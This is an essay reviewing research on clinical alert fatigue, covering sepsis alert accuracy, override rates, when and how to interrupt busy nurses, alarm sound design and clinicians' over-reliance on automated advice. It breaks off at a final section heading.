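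Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it first appears. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. Tuttle and colleagues found a more serious problem, which is that patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay, and muting it can hide a later alert that would have come at the right time. In their study, muting lowered the model's score for ranking patients by risk from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

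A newer approach is to have a language model read the clinical notes before an alert goes out. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added one to COMPOSER, a sepsis model used at the University of California San Diego. When COMPOSER's score is very high, the alert goes out as before. When the score is borderline, the language model extracts signs and symptoms from the notes, and a separate calculation ranks the conditions that could explain them. The system issues an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. In six weeks of live use in two emergency departments, this raised the share of alerts that were correct (the PPV) from 25% to 58%, while sensitivity stayed at 71%.

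That is far better than Epic's figures, but 18% of the patients in the test had sepsis, several times the rate in the Epic studies. If COMPOSER kept the same sensitivity and specificity where 3.3% of patients had sepsis, as in the Boston hospitals, the formula would give a PPV of about 17% with the language model and 5% without it. This is a rough estimate because it treats the published figures as counts of patients. The language model would still remove most of the false alerts, but most of the remaining alerts would be wrong.

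Some false alerts are also useful. Two clinicians on the COMPOSER team reviewed 50 of COMPOSER's false alerts and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert appeared. A nurse would probably not consider those alerts a waste of time. But the hospital doctors whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed in Boston rarely found their own sepsis alerts accurate or informative, and one said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

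### Overload and distrust

Alert fatigue has two main explanations. One is overload: people receive more messages than they have the time or attention to sort through, so they miss good alerts among the bad. The other is learned distrust: people find out from experience that an alert is usually wrong and stop acting on it. Either can happen without the other. Thirty accurate alerts in an hour can overload people who still trust them, and an alert that appears only once a week can lose people's trust if it is nearly always false.

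In some experiments, people act on a signal about as often as it turns out to be right, a pattern called probability matching. If the staff in the 1,000-patient example did this, they would act on 14% of alerts under the sensitive setting and help about two patients. Under the strict setting, they would act on 38% and help between four and five.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct test in a clinic. It covers about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccinations and screening, and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per visit. The likelihood fell by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same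 patient in the same year. Acceptance did not depend on how many patients or visits a clinician had.

Ancker and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of overload. But clinicians have often already judged a repeated reminder unhelpful, so distrust would also explain why they ignored repeats. When clinicians had dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. The 30% figure is also hard to interpret. If only one of a visit's five reminders is worth acting on, the acceptance rate will be low even if the clinician reads all five carefully.

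Other studies support both overload and distrust as explanations. In one cited study, the only factor linked to wrongly dismissed drug warnings was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time, which fits overload. Distrust would explain why one Australian doctor whom Newton and colleagues interviewed had stopped responding without feeling overwhelmed. The doctor felt no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because they were so poor that nobody relied on them.

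A third possibility is that people get used to an alert, however accurate it is. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that responses peaked early and then fell for only one, which was for flu vaccination. That fall probably had more to do with the season, as more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders are too few to rule out the possibility that people get used to alerts. In an earlier study, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

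Nobody has established how strongly the number of alarms affects alarm fatigue, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the fatigue, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a German survey, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. But only 70 nurses took part, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

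Overload and distrust call for different remedies. If staff are overloaded, the hospital should send fewer alerts at once, even if that means dropping some accurate but less important ones, and should reduce the other demands on staff. If staff distrust an alert, it has to become more accurate, and they need to see that it has. Muting repeats may relieve overload, but it won't reduce distrust if 86% of the remaining alerts are still wrong. A higher alert threshold helps with both problems. In the example, it cuts the number of alerts from 114 to about 32 and nearly triples the share that are correct, but it also misses four more patients.

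### What overrides can show

Hospitals often judge alerts by the override rate, the share that staff dismiss. This rate is easy to measure, but a high one doesn't by itself mean that patients are being harmed. In the 1,000-patient example, a nurse with perfect judgement would dismiss all 98 false alerts and accept all 16 true ones, an override rate of 86%.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from one year at a hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, and many of those overrides were probably right. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded, although an earlier dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it. Only about 10% of the alerts were for the exact drug listed as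 the allergy, while the rest were for related drugs.

Other figures from the same hospital are less reassuring. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was milder. They also overrode 98.8% when there was no record of the patient having had the drug. If prescribers had been weighing each alert, these rates might have differed more. Masud and colleagues accept that habit may explain many of the overrides. Informal conversations with doctors there suggested that some expect such alerts and pick a meaningless reason to get past them. The override rate alone is not enough to tell this habit from good judgement.

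A more informative measure would count how often staff act on correct alerts and how often they act on incorrect ones. Someone would have to review a sample of patient records to tell the two apart, which takes time. The hospital should also measure whether patients get treatment sooner and do better than similar patients without the alert. Of the 11 studies of sepsis warnings in emergency care covered by *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured what happened after the alerts went into use.

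Trials that measure whether alerts speed up treatment have mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which a warning to the care team combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the warning group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai trial from the same review, an AI alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a randomised test by Scott and colleagues in which a septic shock alert made no material difference to the share of patients who received early treatment, which was 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it.

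In a study by Gallo and colleagues from the same review, an alert for deterioration brought a nurse and a physician together to discuss the patient. Among patients whose scores were close to the threshold, those just above it were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation in care than those just below. It's unclear how much of this difference came from the alert and how much from the meeting, just as the effects of the warning and the pharmacist can't be separated in the first antibiotic trial. This is a reason to evaluate an alert together with the response it is meant to prompt, including who receives it and when.

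The data on deaths are harder to interpret. At five hospitals that used a sepsis system called TREWS, after adjusting for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours than among the other patients with alerts. But the study did not randomise response times, so clinicians may have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat.

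### Removing alerts

A few alerts often account for many of the overrides, so a hospital may not need to review every alert at once. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that the Mayo Clinic had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, but 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One prompted doctors to verify a patient's medications and appeared more than 300,000 times in six months, with an override rate of 99%. It often appeared because a doctor had opened the record before the pharmacist had finished checking the list. Another prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. Staff overrode it 98% of the time, partly because an old diagnosis of depression could trigger it even when the patient had come in for something else. Because assessing suicide risk is important, the hospital would do better to correct the trigger than to remove the alert.

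Masud and colleagues estimate that an Alabama hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its drug allergy alerts by checking whether the patient had already received the drug. They call for more research on whether this would be safe. Ancker and colleagues favour cutting repeated reminders and drug alerts for the same patient, which made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts in their study.

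There is less evidence that removing bad alerts makes people respond better to the rest. At one children's hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital withdrew irrelevant drug alerts. The rate would have fallen even if pharmacists had responded to the other alerts as before, because they had nearly always dismissed the withdrawn ones. A better test would compare responses to the remaining alerts before and after the change.

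Hospitals also find it easier to add alerts than to remove them. Four of the eight most troublesome long-standing alerts at the Mayo Clinic existed to meet regulatory requirements. At the Boston hospital, a committee member told Khan and Schnipper that opinion leaned towards "over alerting is better than under alerting". An information systems employee there considered an alert "really good" if staff accepted it 20% of the time. These are the views of a few people at one hospital, but they suggest why the number of alerts keeps growing. The hospital runs new alerts silently for a few weeks before release to count the false ones, but it has been less thorough about reviewing alerts already in use, and changing one can take months.

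## When should a system interrupt someone who is busy?

Even a correct alert can do harm if it makes a nurse lose count while measuring a dose. Whether an alert is worth that risk depends on how likely it is to be right, how much a delay would matter and what the nurse is doing. In the late 1990s, researchers at Microsoft developed a way to calculate this trade-off for email alerts.

### Weighing delay against interruption

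Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, proposed that a computer should send an alert only when the expected benefit of telling the user now exceeds the expected cost of the interruption. They measured the benefit against sending no alert at all, since people look at their messages from time to time anyway. On a ward, the realistic alternative is often a later alert at a better moment, and the rule then becomes:

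interrupt now if *p* × *L* > *C*(now) − *C*(later)

Here *p* is the probability that the alert is right, *L* is the harm from delaying it if it is right, and the two *C*s are the harm from interrupting now and the harm from interrupting later.

Suppose interrupting a nurse who is preparing medication does 1 unit of harm, and waiting five minutes, until the syringe is ready, lowers this to 0.2. If the alert is right, the delay adds 2 units of harm. When the alert has a 20% chance of being right, the expected harm from waiting is 0.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, so the system should wait. At 60%, the expected harm from waiting is 0.2 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4, so interrupting now is better. The two options have the same expected harm at 40%.

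Many hospital alerts are right much less than 40% of the time. An alert that is usually wrong can still justify an interruption if it warns of a condition that kills within minutes. For example, if the delay did 10 units of harm instead of 2, the break-even point would fall from 40% to 8%.

The length of the wait matters too. If the harm builds up steadily, 2 units over five minutes is 0.4 a minute. When an alert has a 60% chance of being right, each minute of delay therefore adds 0.24 units of expected harm. Waiting for the syringe saves 0.8 units, so it is worthwhile for up to 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Even the more reliable alert should wait if the nurse is about to finish.

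Horvitz and colleagues also considered how soon the user would check for messages without an alert. An alert is worth less to a nurse who checks the patient list every few minutes than to one who will be in an isolation room for half an hour. They also considered combining several messages into one alert. If an interruption does 1 unit of harm, a message worth 0.4 units doesn't justify it. Three such messages in one alert are worth 1.2 units, which is enough even if the longer alert does 1.1 units of harm. Horvitz and colleagues point out that adding the values like this overstates the total when messages repeat one another. One of the junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed wanted a single alert when all the blood tests ordered were back.

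Sending no alerts also has a drawback, because people then have to check for themselves. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked office workers to turn off email notifications for a week. Some then opened their email more often and others less. When notifications were on, only about a quarter had led people to switch to their email at once, but people valued knowing what had arrived.

### Four ways to interrupt

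McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested four ways of delivering an interruption. The ward examples in this table are invented:

| Method | How it works | Example on a ward |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The message takes over at once | A pop-up covers the medication screen |
| Negotiated | The system announces a message and the person chooses when to open it | A light flashes on the trolley and the nurse opens the message when ready |
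| Mediated | Software estimates how busy the person is and picks the moment | The message waits until the nurse has signed for the antibiotic |
| Scheduled | Messages arrive at set times | Messages arrive on the hour |

Thirty-six volunteers, mostly students, played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. In each round of four and a half minutes, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 small matching puzzles interrupted the game. Each puzzle hid the game while the diplomats kept falling. In one version of the game, called negotiated, a flash lasting 0.15 seconds announced each puzzle, and players pressed a key when they wanted to see it. The mediated version counted the diplomats on screen and held the puzzles back until there were few diplomats or too many puzzles were waiting. The scheduled version delivered puzzles every 25 seconds.

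Players performed best overall with the negotiated method. In an example McFarlane gives, one player saved 80 of 118 diplomats without interruptions, 65 with the negotiated method, 46 with each of the immediate and mediated methods, and 39 with the scheduled method. Players finished the puzzles slightly sooner with immediate interruption, so McFarlane recommends it where small delays are critical.

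The mediated result ought to worry designers who want software to choose when to interrupt. The software had an exact count of the diplomats in the air, which is far more information than a hospital's software has about a nurse. Yet across the whole group, the number of diplomats saved did not differ significantly between mediated and immediate interruption. The software used a crude rule and didn't show players that puzzles were waiting, so a better version might have done well. McFarlane also cites the objection that people who delegate interruptions to software then have to supervise it, which applies to any version.

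The negotiated method has its own problems outside a game. The puzzles were all equally important, but a nurse who sees a flashing light needs to know roughly how urgent the message is before deciding to leave it. Deciding also takes effort, and McFarlane cites a study in which people sometimes preferred an immediate interruption for that reason. A nurse whose hands are full can't press a button to postpone a message. Some messages will stay unopened, so a ward would need a rule for handling them.

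Letting each member of staff choose a method may not work well, because the players' ratings of their own skill with interruptions did not correlate strongly with how well they did. McFarlane thinks the most likely reason is that people can't judge this ability in themselves.

### Breakpoints

A breakpoint is a moment between two steps of a task, when an interruption does less harm. People largely agree on where breakpoints are. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) reports that observers watching videos of someone folding clothes or washing dishes generally placed the boundaries between steps within a second of one another. Breakpoints vary in size. A programmer reaches a small one when switching from editing code to testing it, and a large one when leaving the program to put on music.

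In the controlled experiments that Iqbal and Bailey review, people who received notifications at breakpoints got back to work faster and felt less frustrated than those who received them immediately. Larger breakpoints helped more. In another study they cite, people took up to 27% longer to finish a task and made up to twice as many errors when notifications arrived in the middle of it.

In those experiments on breakpoints, the researchers fixed the steps of the task and marked the breakpoints beforehand, and an experimenter sent each notification by hand. A real system has to find the breakpoints itself. Iqbal and Bailey built Oasis to do this using mouse and keyboard activity and events inside the program. When they tested detection software of this kind in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), it found breakpoints reasonably well but was worse than expected at telling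 large ones from small ones. A system that can't tell them apart may deliver a message between two sentences instead of at the end of the document.

Office software can detect most of what an office worker does, but hospital software can detect only the parts of a nurse's work that involve a computer. It could probably recognise some breakpoints, such as the moment after a nurse signs for a dose, because the record changes then, but it would miss others, such as the end of a conversation with a patient's family.

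### Waiting, but not for ever

A busy person may not reach a breakpoint for a long time. Bounded deferral holds a message until the person is free or a set time limit runs out. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) examined computer logs from 113 Microsoft employees over three working days to see how long people would have to wait. The employees had written their own rules for what counted as busy, based on computer activity and nearby conversation. The logs contained 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average and mostly ended within two minutes.

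The average wait for a message would be a little longer than the average spell, because a message that arrives at random is more likely to fall in a long spell than a short one. If the spells have a mean length *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, the average wait is (*μ*² + *σ*²)/2*μ*. With a mean of 43 seconds and a standard deviation of 52, the average wait is 53 seconds. This is still under a minute, so it still supports deferring messages in that office.

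Horvitz and colleagues then used a week of email from two employees to calculate what would have happened if notifications could be delayed by up to four minutes. Notifications arriving at busy times would have dropped from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to 0 for the other. Neither employee worked with the delays, so the calculation doesn't show whether they would have got more done or missed something important.

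The best limit depends on how busy spells behave. Roughly, the system should keep waiting as long as

(chance of a breakpoint in the next minute) × (saving from waiting for it) > (expected harm from another minute's delay)

In the medication example, the saving is 0.8. An alert with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 a minute, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakpoint in the next minute is above 30%. For an alert with a 20% chance of being right, the threshold is 10%. In an office where most busy spells are short and a few are very long, someone who has already been busy for several minutes is probably in a long one. The chance of a breakpoint therefore falls as the wait goes on, and the limit should be set at the point where that chance no longer justifies waiting. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* gives a more general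 mathematical treatment, with simple tests for finding the best limit.

On a ward at 6:30 a.m., one busy spell may follow another without a break. Most messages would then reach the deferral limit and appear later, but at no better a moment. A hospital considering bounded deferral should first measure how often its nurses are free, because the office figures are weak evidence for a ward.

### Sending the alert to someone else

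A system can also avoid interrupting a busy nurse by alerting a person or team whose work the interruption would disrupt less. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, did this with the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores each patient's risk of serious decline from 0 to 100. A committee there decided to alert the rapid response team, the critical care staff who come to patients in trouble on ordinary wards. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the committee wanted to prevent delays and spare the bedside nurse and the patient's main doctor extra administrative work. Team members get a text message with the main reason for the alert.

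The score updates every 15 minutes, and an alert goes out when it passes 60. As Pennic (2026) explains in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, the system sends no alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours. The system at Duke's hospitals pages staff about a patient at risk and then silences further alerts on that patient for six hours, according to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute. Such pauses can hide a new problem, as muting sepsis alerts can.

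Thomas Nahass and colleagues evaluated the New Jersey programme in a 2026 study in the journal *NEJM AI*. They compared outcomes before and after its introduction among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main results:

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
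| Stays in which the rapid response team was called | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower in the later period. Pennic writes that the study "proved" the alerts drove this reduction, but this kind of comparison cannot prove causation.

The hospitals combined staff training with alerts in the electronic record and automatic messages to the team, and the researchers attribute the fall in deaths to all three together. The group was also still installing its new record system, which can itself change how quickly staff notice a problem. The group began testing the index in 2023 and introduced it across its hospitals in March 2024, while the last stage of the installation was due that October.

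The patients may have changed too. The odds of death fell by about 24% in the raw data and 18% after adjustment, so the later patients seem to have been at somewhat lower risk to begin with. Adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers measure. Unmeasured differences are a particular danger here because the score itself determines who counts as high-risk. If nurses began recording vital signs more often, for example, the score might have flagged more patients who were only briefly unwell, and the death rate in the high-risk group would have fallen even if the system had saved no one.

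The size of the effect is another reason for caution. An 18% reduction in the odds of death, starting from a death rate of 23.1%, is about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. The team was called during about 12 more stays per 100. If those extra calls explained the whole reduction, roughly one in four of them would have saved a life, which would be remarkable. The team may also have arrived sooner for patients it would have seen anyway, but some of the reduction probably had other causes.

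Studies of other warning systems make it plausible that the benefit is real, but they don't show that the choice of recipient caused it. Gallo and colleagues linked an alert based on the same Epic score to fewer escalations in care (*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*). Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a non-randomised study in which real-time alerts were associated with more escalations and fewer deaths. In an earlier before-and-after study summarised by Monash Health (2023), deaths fell significantly after automatic paging began only on the unit with older, sicker patients.

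Stronger evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without a warning system that analyses nurses' notes in real time. NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it. The trial didn't compare different recipients for the warnings. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (2026) found mixed effects on mortality across the wider literature and a frequent risk of bias in the studies. A hospital could test who should receive an alert by sending the same one to the bedside nurse on some wards and to the rapid response team on others.

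Even if routing works, it only moves interruptions to other staff. The New Jersey teams had nearly 50% more calls from high-risk patients, and a team can see only one patient at a time. The nurse still has to stop when the team arrives and asks about the patient.

### When the operator has to leave a robot

Sometimes people have to stop using the system because something else interrupts them. Emergency department staff are interrupted as often as every six minutes, and a doctor examining a patient through a remote robot will be interrupted too. The designer has to decide what the robot does until the doctor returns to it.

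Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Robot, Uninterrupted*, asked 12 emergency physicians to perform an ultrasound scan with a simulated mobile robot that had a camera and an arm. The physicians saw recorded footage that changed as they pressed the controls. An experimenter playing a colleague interrupted them while they talked to the patient, while they picked up the probe and just before the scan. One interruption was about a patient ready to go home, another was about a patient whose blood pressure had suddenly dropped, and the third was a call from an orthopaedic specialist who would be unavailable for the next two hours.

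The physicians could ignore an interruption or deal with it. If they dealt with it, they could have the robot carry on with the task, answer simple questions from the patient, forward the questions to them or do nothing. A forwarded question appeared 20 seconds into the other conversation, interrupting the physician a second time. When the physicians came back, a message reminded them what they had been doing and sometimes reported what the robot had learned from the patient.

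The physicians disagreed about which of these behaviours were appropriate. The study was qualitative and used no real patients, so it is more useful for finding options than for judging their safety. The reminder is probably the safest behaviour to copy, since it helps people find their place and doesn't require the robot to act alone.

### What the system doesn't know

Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe a nurse called Susan who is checking on a patient in room 403 when a virtual nurse sends her an alert to go to room 412, where another patient is at risk of falling. Susan never learns the virtual nurse's name or location. Her story is a composite of several real nurses' experiences, so it can't show how often this happens. But it does show the difficulty with every method above, which is that the person or system sending the alert has some information about room 412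 but may have none about room 403.

Emory extended AI fall alerts to five hospitals after a pilot reported fewer falls, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). Counting falls measures the benefit to the patients being monitored, but a full evaluation would also look for harm to other patients when nurses leave them to answer an alert.

Because a computer is usually uncertain about what its user is doing, Horvitz and colleagues estimated the probability of each possible activity and used those probabilities to calculate the average disruption an interruption would cause. They based the estimates on clues including the user's calendar, the time of day, computer activity and the sound in the room. The calendar and sound would be less useful on a hospital ward, because a nurse's calendar would show only "night shift" and the ward is noisy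 whether or not that nurse is busy.

The decision rule can be used to estimate the value of knowing what the nurse is doing. Suppose the nurse is equally likely to be preparing a drug, when an interruption does 1 unit of harm, or doing paperwork, when it does 0.2. The alert has a 30% chance of being right, and the other numbers are as before, so the expected harm from waiting is 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. A system that can't distinguish the two activities always interrupts, because the expected harm from interrupting is 0.6. Half of those interruptions come during drug preparation. A system that can distinguish them waits during drug preparation and interrupts during paperwork, which reduces the expected harm by a sixth, to 0.5.

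Urgency is just as hard to estimate. A risk score may estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, but the consequences of delay also depend on how quickly that could happen and who is available to help. The orthopaedic specialist's call was about a broken leg, which is rarely an emergency, but postponing it could have delayed the patient's care for hours, and a system could not have learned that from the patient's vital signs. The two physicians whom Matsumoto and colleagues consulted while designing their study said they also weigh the stage of the task, the flow of patients through the department and their relationships with colleagues.

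The harm from interrupting and the harm from not interrupting are also hard to compare because they fall on different patients. A hospital that sets a threshold for interruptions is deciding how to weigh one patient's risk against another's, even if it never states those weights explicitly.

Rough categories can still support reasonable choices. Horvitz and colleagues' email system sorted messages into low, medium and high urgency and let users set a separate limit for each, showing how many interruptions an hour to expect. On a ward, a suspected cardiac arrest should interrupt a nurse whatever else is going on. If the harm from delay in the last example were 20 units instead of 2, the system would interrupt in both cases, and sensing the nurse's activity would not improve the decision. A routine reminder can wait on a list. Better sensing is mainly useful for the alerts in between, such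 as a sepsis warning that is probably wrong but could matter within the hour.

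## How should an AI system present information to a tired or busy person?

A well-timed message can still fail if a nurse is facing away from the screen, mistakes the sound for another alarm, or follows bad advice because there is no time to check it. Designers know a fair amount about making signals noticeable and recognisable. Preventing people from following bad advice is harder, because a message they can act on quickly is also easy to accept when it is wrong.

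### Sight, sound and touch

Text on a screen can give details and stays there until someone reads it, but only people who look at the screen will see it. A sound reaches people whichever way they are facing, though other noise can mask it and it disturbs everyone nearby. A vibration from a wearable device works in a loud room and disturbs only the wearer, but it can't convey much more than "look at the screen".

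Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good Vibrations*, tested vibration alerts in a flight simulator. Pilots can miss a change in the autopilot's mode when only a small change on a display signals it. When a vibration signalled the change, they noticed more of the changes, responded faster, and did no worse on their other visual tasks. Vibration alerts would be harder to use in a hospital. English hospitals generally require staff to be bare below the elbow around patients, which rules out a wristband, and a nurse lifting someone might not feel a device clipped to a pocket.

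A second channel helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. If a nurse misses a light 30% of the time and a sound 20% of the time, and the misses are unrelated, the nurse misses both only 6% of the time. But an absorbing task can make the nurse miss both, so the real benefit is probably smaller. For the nurse with the syringe, a brief sound could signal a message, and text beside the syringe could give the details. Speech would suit the details less well, because the nurse may be talking to a patient and can't reread a spoken sentence.

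### Alarm sounds

IEC 60601-1-8 is an international safety standard for alarms on medical equipment. Its 2006 and 2012 versions specified eight melodies for different kinds of problem, such as trouble with the heart or oxygen. The melodies had the same rhythm, tone quality and octave, so they differed only in tune, as Edworthy, Talbot and Martin explain in *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (2025). In a 2008 study by Wee and Sanderson, only one of 22 nurses could identify every alarm after two training sessions.

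Devices often use the same alarm for every problem, so a nurse who hears it twice can't tell whether the first problem is continuing or a second one has started.

The 2020 version of the standard recommends auditory icons, which are sounds that resemble the problem. The icon for ventilation is a person breathing in and out, the one for oxygen is bubbling, and the one for a power failure is a power saw that won't start. *Auditory icon alarms are more accurately and quickly identified* (2018) tested icons on 20 anaesthesia providers in a simulated clinical setting. Those who heard icons identified 88% of alarms correctly, compared with 43% for those who heard the standard melodies, and responded in 12 seconds instead of 15.

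Edworthy and colleagues found a smaller difference among 83 volunteers, most of them young women, who did a memory task on a computer while listening for alarms. In scenarios with about 12 alarms, they correctly identified an average of about 10.7 icons or 9.6 tonal alarms. They had only three sounds to learn, so the tonal alarms were less likely to confuse them. Edworthy also led the research behind the new sounds, so more independent tests would be useful. *The Recognizability and Localizability of Auditory Alarms* compared four new sets of sounds with the old one. Nearly all were easier to recognise and to locate, which helps when a nurse needs to know which bed an alarm is coming from.

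Manufacturers have been slow to adopt icons. Some have made the existing tones more pleasant instead, which can make them harder to tell apart. Hunn, Nöthiger and colleagues (2025), in *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms*, tested 77 anaesthesia staff in Zurich before and after their operating rooms introduced softer sounds from Philips. Most preferred the new sounds, but their ability to judge an alarm's priority changed:

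| Priority | Correct with old sounds | Correct with softer sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 88% |
| Medium | 81% | 62% |
| High | 81% | 89% |

Staff often mistook Philips's new medium-priority alarms for low-priority ones, even after using them for at least four months. Alarms can be made more pleasant without becoming harder to recognise. In an experiment described in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Study finds more pleasant sounding medical device alarms could reduce annoyance* (2024), 44 people recognised six melodies about as well on a synthesised xylophone as in the standard tones. The researchers changed only the tone quality, while Philips also changed pitch and timing.

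The standard's icons don't suit an AI risk score, because no everyday sound resembles "this patient may deteriorate within hours". *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* notes that intuitive icons are hard to design and suggests "pointer" sounds, which convey an alarm's priority, as a practical alternative. A pointer and a line of text may be enough for a risk score. Spoken alarms can outperform icons, according to Edworthy and colleagues, but the standards committees did not consider them viable, partly because a global standard would have to choose a language and because patients and visitors would understand every alarm.

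### What a message should contain

A doctor told Newton and colleagues that alerts of about ten words got the most attention, which gives a rough idea of how much a busy person will read. Ten words are enough to identify the patient, the problem and the next step, as in "Bed 4: risk rising, check breathing". "Bed 4: breathing rate up from 14 to 26, check now" is only slightly longer, and it also lets the nurse check the warning by counting breaths for half a minute. However, a risk score may combine dozens of measurements, so the clearest one may not be the main reason the score rose.

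Longer explanations help less than one might expect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points with advice from a deliberately biased model. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, which was not a significant improvement, even though the highlighted areas could have shown them that the model was relying on irrelevant features. A nurse with only a few seconds is even less likely to work this out. An explanation is most useful when checking it takes much less time than assessing the patient from scratch.

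Extra information can help a tired person if it saves them mental work. In *Strategy development pilot study of sleep-restricted operators using small satellites with displays*, Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues (2018) found that operators who were short of sleep in their first session benefited from added cues about how the satellites were moving. This was a pilot study, so it only suggests that the display with the least information isn't always the easiest to use.

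Summaries have a different weakness, because the reader can't see what they leave out or get wrong. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy* (Goodman, Yi and Morgan, 2024) describes a language model's summary of a chest X-ray report that added "fever" to a patient's chills and cough, which could lead a doctor to suspect pneumonia and prescribe antibiotics. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but an accurate summary can still omit that a blood result is two days old. A link from each line to the original entry would let the reader check the line that matters without reading the whole record.

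In *Telepresence Robots for Dynamic, Safety-Critical Environments* (Matsumoto and Riek, 2024), 12 emergency physicians tried a simulated telemedicine robot and generally thought its reminders helped them return to their task quickly after an interruption. But one physician suggested that a robot that made multitasking easier could lead staff to switch tasks more often.

### Why people accept wrong advice

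Over-reliance means accepting an automated system's output, or failing to monitor it, when checking would have revealed an error. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. In two experiments with 40 volunteers in total, automation watched for malfunctions in a flight simulation and the volunteers had to catch any that it missed. In the first experiment, they also had to steer and manage fuel by hand. For some volunteers, the automation's reliability stayed constant, while for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching its failures. In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and volunteers did it very well whether or not the reliability varied.

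This suggests that over-reliance depends a lot on workload. Someone with three tasks has to neglect something, and it is reasonable to neglect the task that usually runs fine without help. Telling people to be more careful doesn't give them more attention to divide among their tasks.

Radiologists can also follow wrong advice when they have nothing else to do. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. After ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

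| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A product that was wrong this often would be unusually poor, so these figures don't show how often AI misleads radiologists in practice. They do show that experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled.

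Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes caused by wrong AI advice more than their number. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but they abandoned initially correct estimates because of wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make people rely more on the wrong advice when it happened. With 28 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in frequency.

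### Does sleep loss increase over-reliance?

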